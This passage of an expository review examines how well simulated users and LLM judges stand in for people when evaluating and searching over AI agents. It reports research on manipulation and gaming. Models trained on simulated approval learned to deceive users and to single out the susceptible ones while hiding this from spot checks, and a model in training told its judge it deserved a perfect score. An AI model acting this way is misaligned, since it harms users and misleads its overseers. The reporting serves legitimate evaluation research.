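Evolutionary experiments often use only one simulated rater. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) evolved computer programs, written answers and charts, with the language model GPT-4o as the judge. A separate model first split each task into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. GPT-4o checked each candidate against this list, and the candidate's fitness was the share of requirements it met. GPT-4o also wrote comments, which a smaller model used to revise the better candidates. The population had only four candidates, and evolution lasted three rounds.

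On a set of software projects, the best of the first four candidates met 48.5% of the requirements on average, and after three rounds the average was 61.9%. Zhao and colleagues advertise a larger rise, from 39.9%, but that is a competing system's score. The share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, probably a loss of one project out of 55. That is too small a change to be evidence of harm, but the higher average didn't produce more finished software.

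On the harder half of an instruction-following test, the share of answers that met every condition rose from 72% to 95%. The average score for charts rose from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100, but only to 54.3 when the judge gave scores without comments. Both baselines were a single attempt by the same smaller model or a similar one. Evolution cost about 17 times as much per chart, so a fairer baseline would have been the best of many charts drawn by the model.

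The judge that guided the search for better charts also supplied the final scores, and Zhao and colleagues report no human ratings of the results. They defend the judge's reliability by showing that it gave nearly the same scores when they added noise to the images or raised its temperature. This rules out large random errors but not a consistent bias, such as always overrating crowded charts. They also found that the judge's scores varied less for good charts than for poor ones. They think this is because good work is easier to agree on, but scores near the top of a scale also have less room to vary.

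Handa, Blincoe and colleagues (2025), in *OPTAGENT*, used a group of simulated shoppers to evolve search queries for Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts. The system takes a customer's query, writes several alternatives, and searches the shop with each. Five simulated shoppers label every product on the first page as irrelevant (−1), partly relevant (0) or fully relevant (1), and decide what they would buy. The fitness of a query is

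fitness = 0.5 × T + 0.4 × A + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−0.02 × P))

where T is the average label of the top ten products, A is the average label of all the products, and P is the value of the purchases. If T is 0.8, A is 0.6 and the shoppers would spend $50, the fitness is 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.70. The search keeps the best three of five queries, fills the other places by combining or altering queries, and runs for four generations.

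Across 1,000 real queries, the evolved versions scored 22.0% higher than the originals. They scored 3.4% higher than the best of eight rewrites that a language model produced without evolution, so most of the improvement came from rewriting the query and choosing a good version. These percentages are hard to interpret because the fitness scale has no natural zero. A rise from 0.50 to 0.61 is a 22% improvement, but if every product label were one point higher, the same rise would be less than 9%.

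Here people did check the simulated shoppers, by judging the relevance of results for 287 randomly chosen queries. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the shoppers' scores, and two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with each other. The shoppers therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but if each human score came from one person, a perfect judge of average human opinion could have reached about 0.73. The check is evidence that the shoppers can tell relevant results from irrelevant ones. It doesn't establish that customers would notice a difference of 3.4%, especially since the search had selected its queries for high scores from these same shoppers.

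The five shoppers were also the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at five temperatures. Handa and colleagues had tried giving the shoppers different personalities, but found that even a harmless trait could lead to discriminatory choices. They acknowledge that varying the temperature leaves the model's biases in place, so averaging the five scores does not remove them.

### Training for simulated approval

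An agent rewarded for the user's approval can also gain by influencing the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train language models in simulations of everyday uses, and rewarded them when the simulated user approved of the conversation. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive these users whenever this won approval.

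When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models also learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read 20 randomly chosen conversations with such a model would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no susceptible user. A cross-simulator test would also miss the problem if none of the other simulated users were susceptible.

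Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They continued training the models on examples of safe behaviour, and they used a language model to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the manipulation became subtler. Such a filter is itself a simulated judge, so training can still reinforce harmful behaviour that the filter misses.

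Simulation suits this question well because no real person is exposed to the manipulation. But the researchers chose how many simulated users were susceptible and what would win them over, so the experiment shows that training for approval can produce targeted harm, not how often it would happen with real customers.

### Errors that simulators share

Simulation is also a good way to study the search itself. Schatzmann and colleagues repeated their training with a million dialogues instead of 100,000 and got the same booking systems. Zeng and colleagues compared two versions of their learning method, one of which penalised individual harmful steps even in successful conversations. This version learned much faster with an 8-billion-parameter agent, but made less difference with a larger one. A developer can use such results to choose a method and a training length before paying anyone to talk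 with the software.

Cross-simulator tests are less useful for estimating the benefit to people, because different simulators can have the same faults. If the errors simply add up, then

gain in training = real gain + shared error + error specific to the training simulator

In an earlier example, simulated raters raised their score for a shop's chatbot from 3.1 to 4.2 points, but real customers gave the new version only 3.2. Suppose a second set of simulated raters gives the old version 3.1 and the new one 3.6. If this second set has no peculiarities of its own, the shop can attribute 0.6 of the 1.1-point gain to the first set's peculiarities. The remaining 0.5 is 0.1 points of real improvement and 0.4 points of error that both sets share, but the shop can't know this without asking customers. Adding more simulated raters would average out their individual errors but not the shared one.

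The three booking systems of 2005 had a fault of this kind. They all began by asking for the origin, destination, date and time at once. On average, they asked for more than 90% of the missing items in each state, compared with 24 to 43% for the hand-written systems. Schatzmann and colleagues point out that so many questions would probably cause misunderstandings with real callers, and some would hang up. None of the simulated callers reacted this way, so the systems trained on the Levin and Pietquin models could ask too much and still pass every test.

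Today's simulators may share errors because developers train most language models to be helpful and cooperative. Some are also connected more directly. When Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, GPT-5.5 supplied the reward and GPT-5.6 identified the awkward habits the simulator was to learn. GPT-5.6 was also one of the nine users in the final test.

Schatzmann and colleagues looked for independent evidence in the original recordings. They measured how similar the system's actions in each real dialogue were to those a trained system would have chosen. An action counted as 1 if it was the trained system's first choice, 1/2 if its second, 1/3 if its third, and so on. If the trained system's strategy was good, dialogues more similar to it should have gone better. Across 643 dialogues, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.28 for the system trained on the Pietquin model, 0.21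 for the Levin model and 0.16 for the bigram model.

The researchers call the last correlation statistically insignificant because it is below 0.195. That threshold is right for about 100 dialogues, but the threshold for 643 is about 0.08, so all three correlations are significant. The ranking comes from conversations with people and agrees with the cross-simulator results. However, the hand-written systems rarely asked for most of the missing items at once, so the recordings offer little evidence of how callers would react to a system that asked four questions in its first sentence.

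## Simulated users compared with people on the same tasks

Researchers can expose the errors that simulators share by comparing simulated users with people. They test the same agent on the same tasks, first with simulated users and then with people. Apart from chance, any difference in the conversations or in the agent's success comes from the users.

### A test that people can take too

Two of the main comparisons use *τ-bench*, a customer-service test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a card that describes what the customer wants. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a thermostat and a keyboard. If the shop has no full-size keyboard with clicky switches and a backlight, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat.

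The agent is a language model that can look up and change orders. It doesn't see the card, so it must learn what the customer wants from the conversation. It must also follow the shop's written policies. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database is in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced, and whether the agent's messages contain any facts that the customer's card lists as things to ask for.

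A language model normally plays the customer. The program checks only the result, so people can take over this role without changes to the agent or the scoring.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. They used three groups to measure how much people differ from one another, since a simulator can hardly be expected to resemble one group more closely than another group of people does.

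They combined six measures in a *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of the measures describe behaviour, and each averages several counts, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If M is the simulator's value for a count and H is the human value, then

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Politeness appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, so GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

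The fifth measure compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated how far the two rates differed at each level. They averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks, and subtracted the result from 100. For the sixth measure, people filled in a survey after each conversation, and a language model rated the same conversations. The score falls as their answers diverge.

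The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, compared with 92.7 between groups of people:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information, such as how early the user gives details | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification, such as questions and expressions of doubt | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction, such as frustration and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
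| Outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Most simulated customers were too easy to serve. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of those people wrote, but only 1% of those GPT-4o wrote. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and confirmed the exact request, finishing in three turns where the participant took eight.

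Simulated customers also tended to go along with mistakes. In an airline task, the agent looked up a booking that didn't match the customer's trip. The human participant said twice that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway.

Simulated customers like these leave out the hardest part of the agent's work. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators. With the most lenient one, it succeeded in 77.8% of tasks and failed about two-fifths less often than with people.

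The four simulators trained specifically to behave like people were exceptions, because the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because these models struggled to follow complicated cards, not because they were realistically difficult. One of them, UserLM, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

More capable language models are not reliably better simulated users. Among OpenAI's models, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fits the earlier finding by Naous and colleagues that better assistants made worse simulated users.

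Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix these faults with a prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and displays of emotion became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one prompt, so a better prompt might still help.

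A simulated customer can score poorly on the average of six measures and still produce success rates close to those with people. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success rates were as close to those with people as the rates of different human groups were to each other. Yet its index was only 60.3, the fourth lowest of the 31, because it wrote and reacted so differently from people. A developer could reasonably choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet over DeepSeek-V3.1 to predict how often an agent will succeed, but might not if the aim is to train an agent on the customer's messages.

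The behavioural scores also compare only overall averages. If 15% of human messages are polite, a simulator gets a perfect politeness score whether every simulated customer is polite 15% of the time or 15% of them are polite all the time. An agent that can serve the first population may fail with some customers in the second.

### Satisfied customers and correct databases

Simulators also rate the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 read the human conversations and rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did, on a scale from 1 to 3. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did.

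A search could avoid these inflated ratings by using the database check as its fitness measure, but the check's results often differ from people's judgments too. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

Both the program's check and the customer's judgment can be wrong. A customer can't see that the agent has entered the wrong keyboard in the database, and later audits found faulty tasks and checks in this version of τ-bench. In some tasks the agent is supposed to refuse, and a customer may not consider that a success, although the program does. But participants also rated efficiency, smoothness and their willingness to reuse the agent almost the same whether the program had passed or failed the conversation. An agent could therefore improve on the check for many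 generations without becoming more pleasant to deal with.

### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

A search usually maximises average success over many tasks and users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can hide large errors. The researchers used τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

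In the first comparison, only the language model that played the customer changed. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking gave results in between. The newer models may have seen the tasks during training, which could account for part of the difference. If a developer switched from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 halfway through a search, the agent would appear to improve by nearly nine percentage points without having changed.

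The researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. To compare the simulated customer with people, they chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successful runs from zero to five. Each participant did four of these tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50% of the time with the simulated customer.

This overall difference looks modest because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The average difference at each level of difficulty was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

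Part of the first error may be due to chance. An agent that truly succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in three. People would then appear to do better than the simulated customer on such tasks even if they behaved exactly like it. Picking out the tasks with the lowest scores makes them look harder than they are, just as picking the winner of a search makes it look better than it is. This effect can't explain the overestimate on the 60% tasks. The average for all retail tasks was above 60%, so chance would tend to raise their scores on a repeat. But that overestimate comes from only three tasks.

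When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. They interpret this as sensitivity to the prompt. However, even if the measured success rates had been exactly right, repeating the five runs with the original prompt would have moved seven or eight tasks on average by chance.

Errors of this kind can mislead a search when the simulated score stays at zero even though the software has improved. Suppose half of a shop's complaints are hard and half are moderate, and the current chatbot resolves 0% of the hard ones and 60% of the moderate ones with simulated customers. With human customers, it resolves 31% of the hard ones and 39% of the moderate ones. One new candidate would raise the rate on hard complaints to 50% with people but leave it at 0% in simulation. Another would raise the rate on moderate complaints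 by five percentage points with both kinds of customer. The search keeps the second candidate, which raises the average rate with people by 2.5 points, and discards the first, which would have raised it by 9.5.

The same thing can happen at the top of the scale. With participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers consistently overestimated success on the easiest tasks. If every candidate already succeeds in simulation, one that makes these tasks easier for real customers scores no higher. Reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task learns nothing when all of them succeed or all fail.

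### Which customers the simulator resembles

Simulated customers fitted some groups of people better than others. The results for participants aged 18 to 34 were:

| Participants | Agent's success with people | Average error of the simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
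| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Differences in success rates between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two US dialect groups was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The simulated customer's average of 50% was almost exactly right for Standard American English speakers overall but about 11 points too high for African American Vernacular English speakers.

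The study can't show that dialect itself caused the difference. All the participants in the first group were White and all those in the second were Black, and although the analysis adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, the groups may have differed in other ways. Their messages were about equally long and polite, but the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25% for the other group. A developer who checked a simulator only for realistic length and politeness would have missed whatever caused this gap.

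Seshadri and colleagues tried to remedy this by giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city. The average error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyan ones and hardly changed for Nigerian ones. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the tasks were again sorted using only five runs each.

A search that optimises average success with such a simulator would mostly adapt the agent to the customers the simulator resembles. Even accurate simulated users wouldn't entirely solve this, because the average can rise while a small group does worse. But they would at least let the developer measure each group's results separately and reject candidates that made any group worse off.

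### What acting does to the comparison

The people in both τ-bench studies were also playing a part, making requests they had been assigned about problems they didn't have. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user and about a quarter to the agent, compared with 40% and about half for the failures with simulated customers.

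They attribute the human errors to the ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance that people naturally bring to a conversation. But some of the errors may come from playing a role. A participant who skims a long card can miss that the customer wants the cheapest lamp, which a real customer would be unlikely to forget. Simulators may therefore overestimate success with real customers by less than these studies suggest.

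For emotions, the bias could go in the opposite direction. Someone who has lost money on a cancelled flight has more reason to be angry than someone paid to pretend, so simulated customers may differ even more from real customers than from the participants. Screening the participants may have had a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants strayed from the card or invented facts, although real customers also stray and misremember. In a check, GPT-5 also rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one of the researchers considered acceptable.

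### More favourable results

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave people more freedom. Their 107 participants chose a mathematics problem to work on with an AI tutor, or a document to write, on their own topic if they wished, with an AI assistant. They held 909 conversations with nine language models and rated each conversation from 1 to 10.

The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate these users. A basic prompt produced wordy, polite messages, so they added a profile of each user based on that person's real conversation. The profile could describe what the user knew about the problem, how long their messages were, and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o also rated the simulated conversations.

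Dou and colleagues divided the results for each kind of task into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty or document type. They measured agreement between people and simulated raters with *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 if both put the groups in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Adding profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a human one.

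Their data also help separate the effect of replacing the user from that of replacing the judge. When the simulated judge rated the real conversations, its correlation with human ratings was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. When the user was simulated too, the correlation fell only to 0.77 for tutoring but to 0.70 for writing. In writing, the simulated user has to reproduce a person's preferences and background, whereas a student and a tutor work on the same fixed problem.

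These correlations are encouraging, but such a simulator would probably be less useful in a search, because the candidates late in a search are more alike than these assistants were. On the writing tasks, people rated all the assistants similarly except for two weak ones, so much of the agreement may come from telling those two apart from the rest.

The profiles also came from conversations with the same assistant that the simulated user then rated. A student may ask for many clarifications because this particular tutor is confusing, and the simulated user then gets that information through the profile. A developer can't get such a profile for a new candidate, because no one has talked with it yet. Dou and colleagues later used a fixed set of profiles to rate 18 assistants, including newer ones, but they had no human ratings of the newer models to compare with the results.

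### Changing the model instead of the prompt

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested whether better prompts could make simulated users write like people in conversational search, where a user looks for information over several messages. A language model with an ordinary prompt wrote 37.5 words per message, while people wrote 12.8.

A prompt could easily correct the length of the simulated messages, but they were still recognisable as simulated. The researchers trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its *AUC*, the probability that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.88 with the ordinary prompt and about 0.85 with the best alternative prompt. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a small language model on real messages, the AUC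 fell to 0.45.

The difference also affected the evaluation. On one set of 116 messages, 86% of people's own queries found nothing relevant. On those failed searches, the simulated user with the ordinary prompt still found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned one. A simulated user prompted to be brief wrote even fewer words than people did, but its searches still did clearly better than theirs. On another set, where people's searches went better, none of the simulated users was detectably biased.

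The human reference messages came from the organisers of a search competition, not from ordinary users of a search engine. Zerhoudi and colleagues also had three people read pairs of dialogues and pick the real one. The readers were right in 28 to 30 of 30 cases when the simulated user had the ordinary prompt, but in only 4 to 11 when it was fine-tuned. The researchers conclude that people can't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user, but someone guessing would almost never get as few as 4 out of 30. At least one reader evidently noticed a difference but mistook the simulated user for the real one.

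Differences in training and task can explain why fine-tuning succeeded here when the fine-tuned simulators on τ-bench did poorly. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained their simulator on the same kind of conversation that they tested it on, and it mainly had to write a plausible next message. The simulators on τ-bench came from other fields and had to keep track of a detailed card throughout a conversation.

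The Carnegie Mellon group behind the τ-bench study has since trained a simulator that transfers better. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 21.4 million interactions and then with reinforcement learning on 23 kinds of task, none of them customer service with tools. On τ-bench, the model scored 93.2 for reaction, compared with 93.5 between groups of people, but its overall index was slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1's 76.0 because it scored lower on outcomes and ratings.

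The reaction score is less impressive than it sounds because it is based on counts of words and phrases that express anger, accusation or a change of plan in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A simulated customer who complained at random moments, but as often as people do, would get a perfect score.

During training, the model also learned to exploit the simulator. In one social task, a language model judged how well the simulated speakers got on with each other, and the model being trained began to say in the conversation that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Such tricks appeared in 20 to 25% of conversations until the researchers penalized them.

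### When the agent changes

A search keeps changing the agent being tested, so simulated users must react to those changes as people would. A simulated customer who is far too polite may still be useful if the politeness adds ten points to every candidate's success rate, but a much more realistic one may distort the ranking if its error varies between candidates.

A simulated user can score well on realism without reacting to what the agent does. For example, a program could replay real customers' messages in their original order, whatever the agent replied. Compared with those customers, it would score 100 on all four behavioural parts of the User-Sim Index, because these measure only the customer's messages. But if a new version of the agent asked for the order number five times in a row, the replayed messages would be no angrier than before.

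To test for this, researchers need human conversations with at least two versions of the agent. Suppose one version asks a single question per message and another asks four, and the share of customers who give up rises from 10% to 25%. A good simulator should show a similar rise, even if its figures are 5% and 20%. If it stays at 5%, a search could add any number of questions, as happened with the simulated callers of 2005.

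Neither τ-bench study has human data of this kind, because people talked with only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with five of the simulators and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The order of the simulators stayed largely the same, but their style scores all rose by 10 to 20 points, so they evidently wrote differently to the new agent. It is unknown whether people would also have written differently, because the human conversations used for comparison were still those with GPT-5.2. SimulatorArena has human ratings for nine assistants, but its profiles came from conversations with those same assistants.

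Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, to see whether the agents rank in the same order. In a search, people should test candidates from both early and late generations. If they talk only with the early ones, the developer can't tell whether the simulator's error has changed since.

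## Simulated judges compared with human ratings

When simulated conversations give misleading scores, the cause may be the simulated user, the simulated judge or both. To test the judge alone, researchers have it rate conversations that people have already rated, then compare the two sets of ratings. How closely they match depends on who those people were and what they were rating.

### Participants, readers and records

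Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle accepts the offer of a voucher but rates the conversation two out of five because she had to explain the damage twice. A stranger who reads the transcript finds the chatbot polite and gives it four. The shop's records show that the chatbot never issued the voucher. A simulated judge that gives the conversation four has predicted the reader's rating, but not the customer's rating or the chatbot's failure to issue the voucher.

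A program can often check the objective result, though on τ-bench its assessment frequently differed from the customer's. The customer's rating matters more to the shop, but asking for one after every conversation is disruptive, so developers often pay outside readers to rate the conversations instead.

In *Predicting Ratings of Real Dialogue Participants from Artificial Data*, Georgila, Gordon and colleagues (2020) measured how much ratings differ between people who take part in a dialogue and people who only read it. Eighteen participants gave orders to a smart-home assistant, such as turning on the bedroom light. A hidden person played the assistant by pressing buttons that produced set sentences. The researchers varied whether the assistant was chatty or direct, whether it spelled out what it had done, and whether it deliberately misunderstood. After each task, participants rated the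 assistant on seven qualities from 1 to 7, and 101 online workers later read and rated the same dialogues.

The researchers then fitted three sets of formulas that predict a rating from the three varied features. One used the participants' ratings, another used the readers' ratings of the same dialogues, and the last used readers' ratings of dialogues with an agenda-based simulated user. They tested all three against participants' ratings of 48 other dialogues:

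| Quality | Correlation between readers and participants | Error, fitted to participants | Error, fitted to readers | Error, fitted to readers of simulated dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| Would recommend | 0.40 | 1.94 | 2.06 | 1.98 |
| Intelligence | 0.39 | 1.32 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| Personality | 0.27 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Friendliness | 0.27 | 1.10 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
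| Enjoyment | 0.25 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Naturalness | 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.23 |

The errors are root mean squares, in points on the seven-point scale. Georgila and colleagues conclude that simulated dialogues could be enough to predict intelligence, naturalness and overall quality. The simulated dialogues predicted friendliness and personality less well, and no formula worked well for predicting enjoyment or willingness to recommend the assistant.

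The readers of the real dialogues were more forgiving of misunderstandings than the participants were. In the formulas for overall quality, a misunderstanding lowers the participants' rating by 2.0 points but the readers' by only 0.9, since the readers didn't have to repeat the order themselves. A chatty style adds 0.4 points with participants and 0.5 with readers. If a search made the assistant chatty but caused misunderstandings in an additional 40% of its dialogues, its score would rise by 0.14 points under the readers' formula and fall by 0.4 under the participants'.

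Readers of the simulated dialogues also deducted 2.0 points for a misunderstanding, which is why that formula did better. It is unclear why they were stricter. With only 48 test dialogues, the lack of a significant difference between two formulas is weak evidence that they are equally good. Each formula can also make only eight different predictions, one for each combination of features, so none could rank one chatty assistant above another that makes the same kinds of mistake.

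### Language models and participants' own ratings

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested four language models as judges on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. They combined the participants' survey answers into a success score, which had a correlation of 0.32 with the best judge's scores.

The judges did well on easy comparisons. When one conversation came from the 91 most successful and the other from the 35 least successful, the best judge picked the more successful one 94% of the time. On more typical pairs, the best result was 66%, and choosing the longer conversation was right 61% of the time.

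For conversations with AI, the researchers used 200 voice calls in which people booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Outside raters compared the calls, and when asked which agent had handled the task better, a rater agreed with the others 84% of the time. The best simulated judge agreed with the raters 65% of the time, the same as a rule that always chooses the shorter call. Strangers tend to talk longer when they enjoy a conversation, but a long booking call usually means something went wrong, so a judge that favours length will do well on conversations between strangers and badly on booking calls.

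All four judges were fairly small open models, and larger ones might do better. The researchers also found that 32 rated conversations were enough to put different judges' scores on a common scale. Rescaling makes published scores easier to compare but leaves each judge's ranking unchanged, so it wouldn't help a search that only ranks candidates.

### Software that talks with itself

In *self-play*, the same model plays both the software and the user, and an automatic measure scores the conversation. Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) checked such an evaluation with people in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*.

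The software asked for donations to a charity. One version planned ahead by drafting two replies, simulating two short continuations of each, and sending the reply with the better predicted outcome. In earlier self-play, this version had produced more positive conversations and a greater intention to donate than the version without planning. Sanders and colleagues had 15 students talk with each version and answer 19 questions.

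The students rated the planning version as friendlier and more confident, which agrees with the self-play result. Their answers about donating did not differ significantly between versions. But they were less willing to use the planning version again, even though a developer who relied on self-play would have chosen it.

The planning version also took 5 to 10 seconds to compute each reply, and students noticed. The delay alone could have put them off, and self-play can't measure impatience if the simulated user never has to wait. Sanders and colleagues suspect that the planning version was also pushier, but the students did not report significantly more pressure. Some of the significant differences may be due to chance, because the study had so few students and tested 19 questions without a reported correction for multiple comparisons.

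### When the ratings change

A learned judge can do well on ratings like those it was trained on but fail on a new set. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues entered a challenge to score conversations for ten qualities, including empathy, trust and relevance (*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, 2025). They trained small models on 244 conversations from other collections and part of the challenge's 185, and kept the rest for validation. They also prompted larger language models to give scores.

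In validation, the best type of trained judge had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with human ratings, compared with 0.22 for the prompted models. On the challenge's own test conversations, both correlations were 0.15.

The human scores had also changed. For relevance, repetition, proactivity and curiosity, the training scale ran from 0 to 100, but most scores lay between 6 and 10. The test scale ran from 1 to 10. A change of scale alone cannot lower a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. But some raters of the training data seem to have used a ten-point scale and others a hundred-point one. If so, a model could do well in validation by recognising which batch a conversation came from, without learning anything about its quality.

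The results fit this explanation. On those four qualities, the trained judge's correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 in validation, but from −0.10 to 0.14 in the test. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and inconsistent annotation.

The challenge's averages also ignore minus signs, so a judge gets credit for ranking conversations backwards. With the signs included, the trained judge averages 0.13 on the test and the prompted models average 0.06.

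### Replies, conversations and systems

Researchers can measure agreement on single replies, on whole conversations, or on the average scores of different systems. Correlations tend to rise from one level to the next because averaging reduces random error. Sanders and colleagues cite earlier studies that found correlations of 0.48 for replies, 0.57 for conversations, and more than 0.7 for six systems. The studies used different judges and tasks, so these figures illustrate the pattern only roughly. Six systems are also too few for a precise estimate. If a study of six found a correlation of 0.85, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.98.

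Agreement on replies also depends on which cases the researchers leave out. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons in MT-Bench, which helped make such judges popular. That figure excluded ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), judges and annotators agreed in 59% of ratings when "about the same" was an allowed answer, and in 76% when those cases were removed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched the human majority 93% of the time when all five raters agreed, but 76% when only two of the five had given the winning label.

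Search needs a judge that can rank similar candidates, and a high correlation across very different systems is poor evidence of that. Let s be the standard deviation of the systems' true ratings and u the standard deviation of the judge's errors. If the errors are independent of the true ratings, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + u²)

Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.9 across systems whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Its errors then have a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. The search produces finalists whose true ratings spread only a third as widely, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the judge's error is unchanged, the correlation among them is

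0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.29²) ≈ 0.57

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Correlation | Chance of ranking two systems correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 56% |

The last column assumes normal distributions. The judge is as accurate as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller.

In practice, the error may change too. Finalists from one search often resemble each other, and if they all write long apologies, a judge that overrates long apologies will overrate them all about equally. That would make the correlation higher than 0.57. It would be lower if the search had found kinds of candidates the judge rates inaccurately, or if the judge had chosen the finalists. The shop can estimate the actual correlation by having people rate several finalists, including some the judge ranked low.

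*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that human evaluators and a language model ranked two closely matched teaching assistants in opposite orders for their feedback on student work. Both assistants were human, so the model wasn't favouring its own writing.

### Position bias

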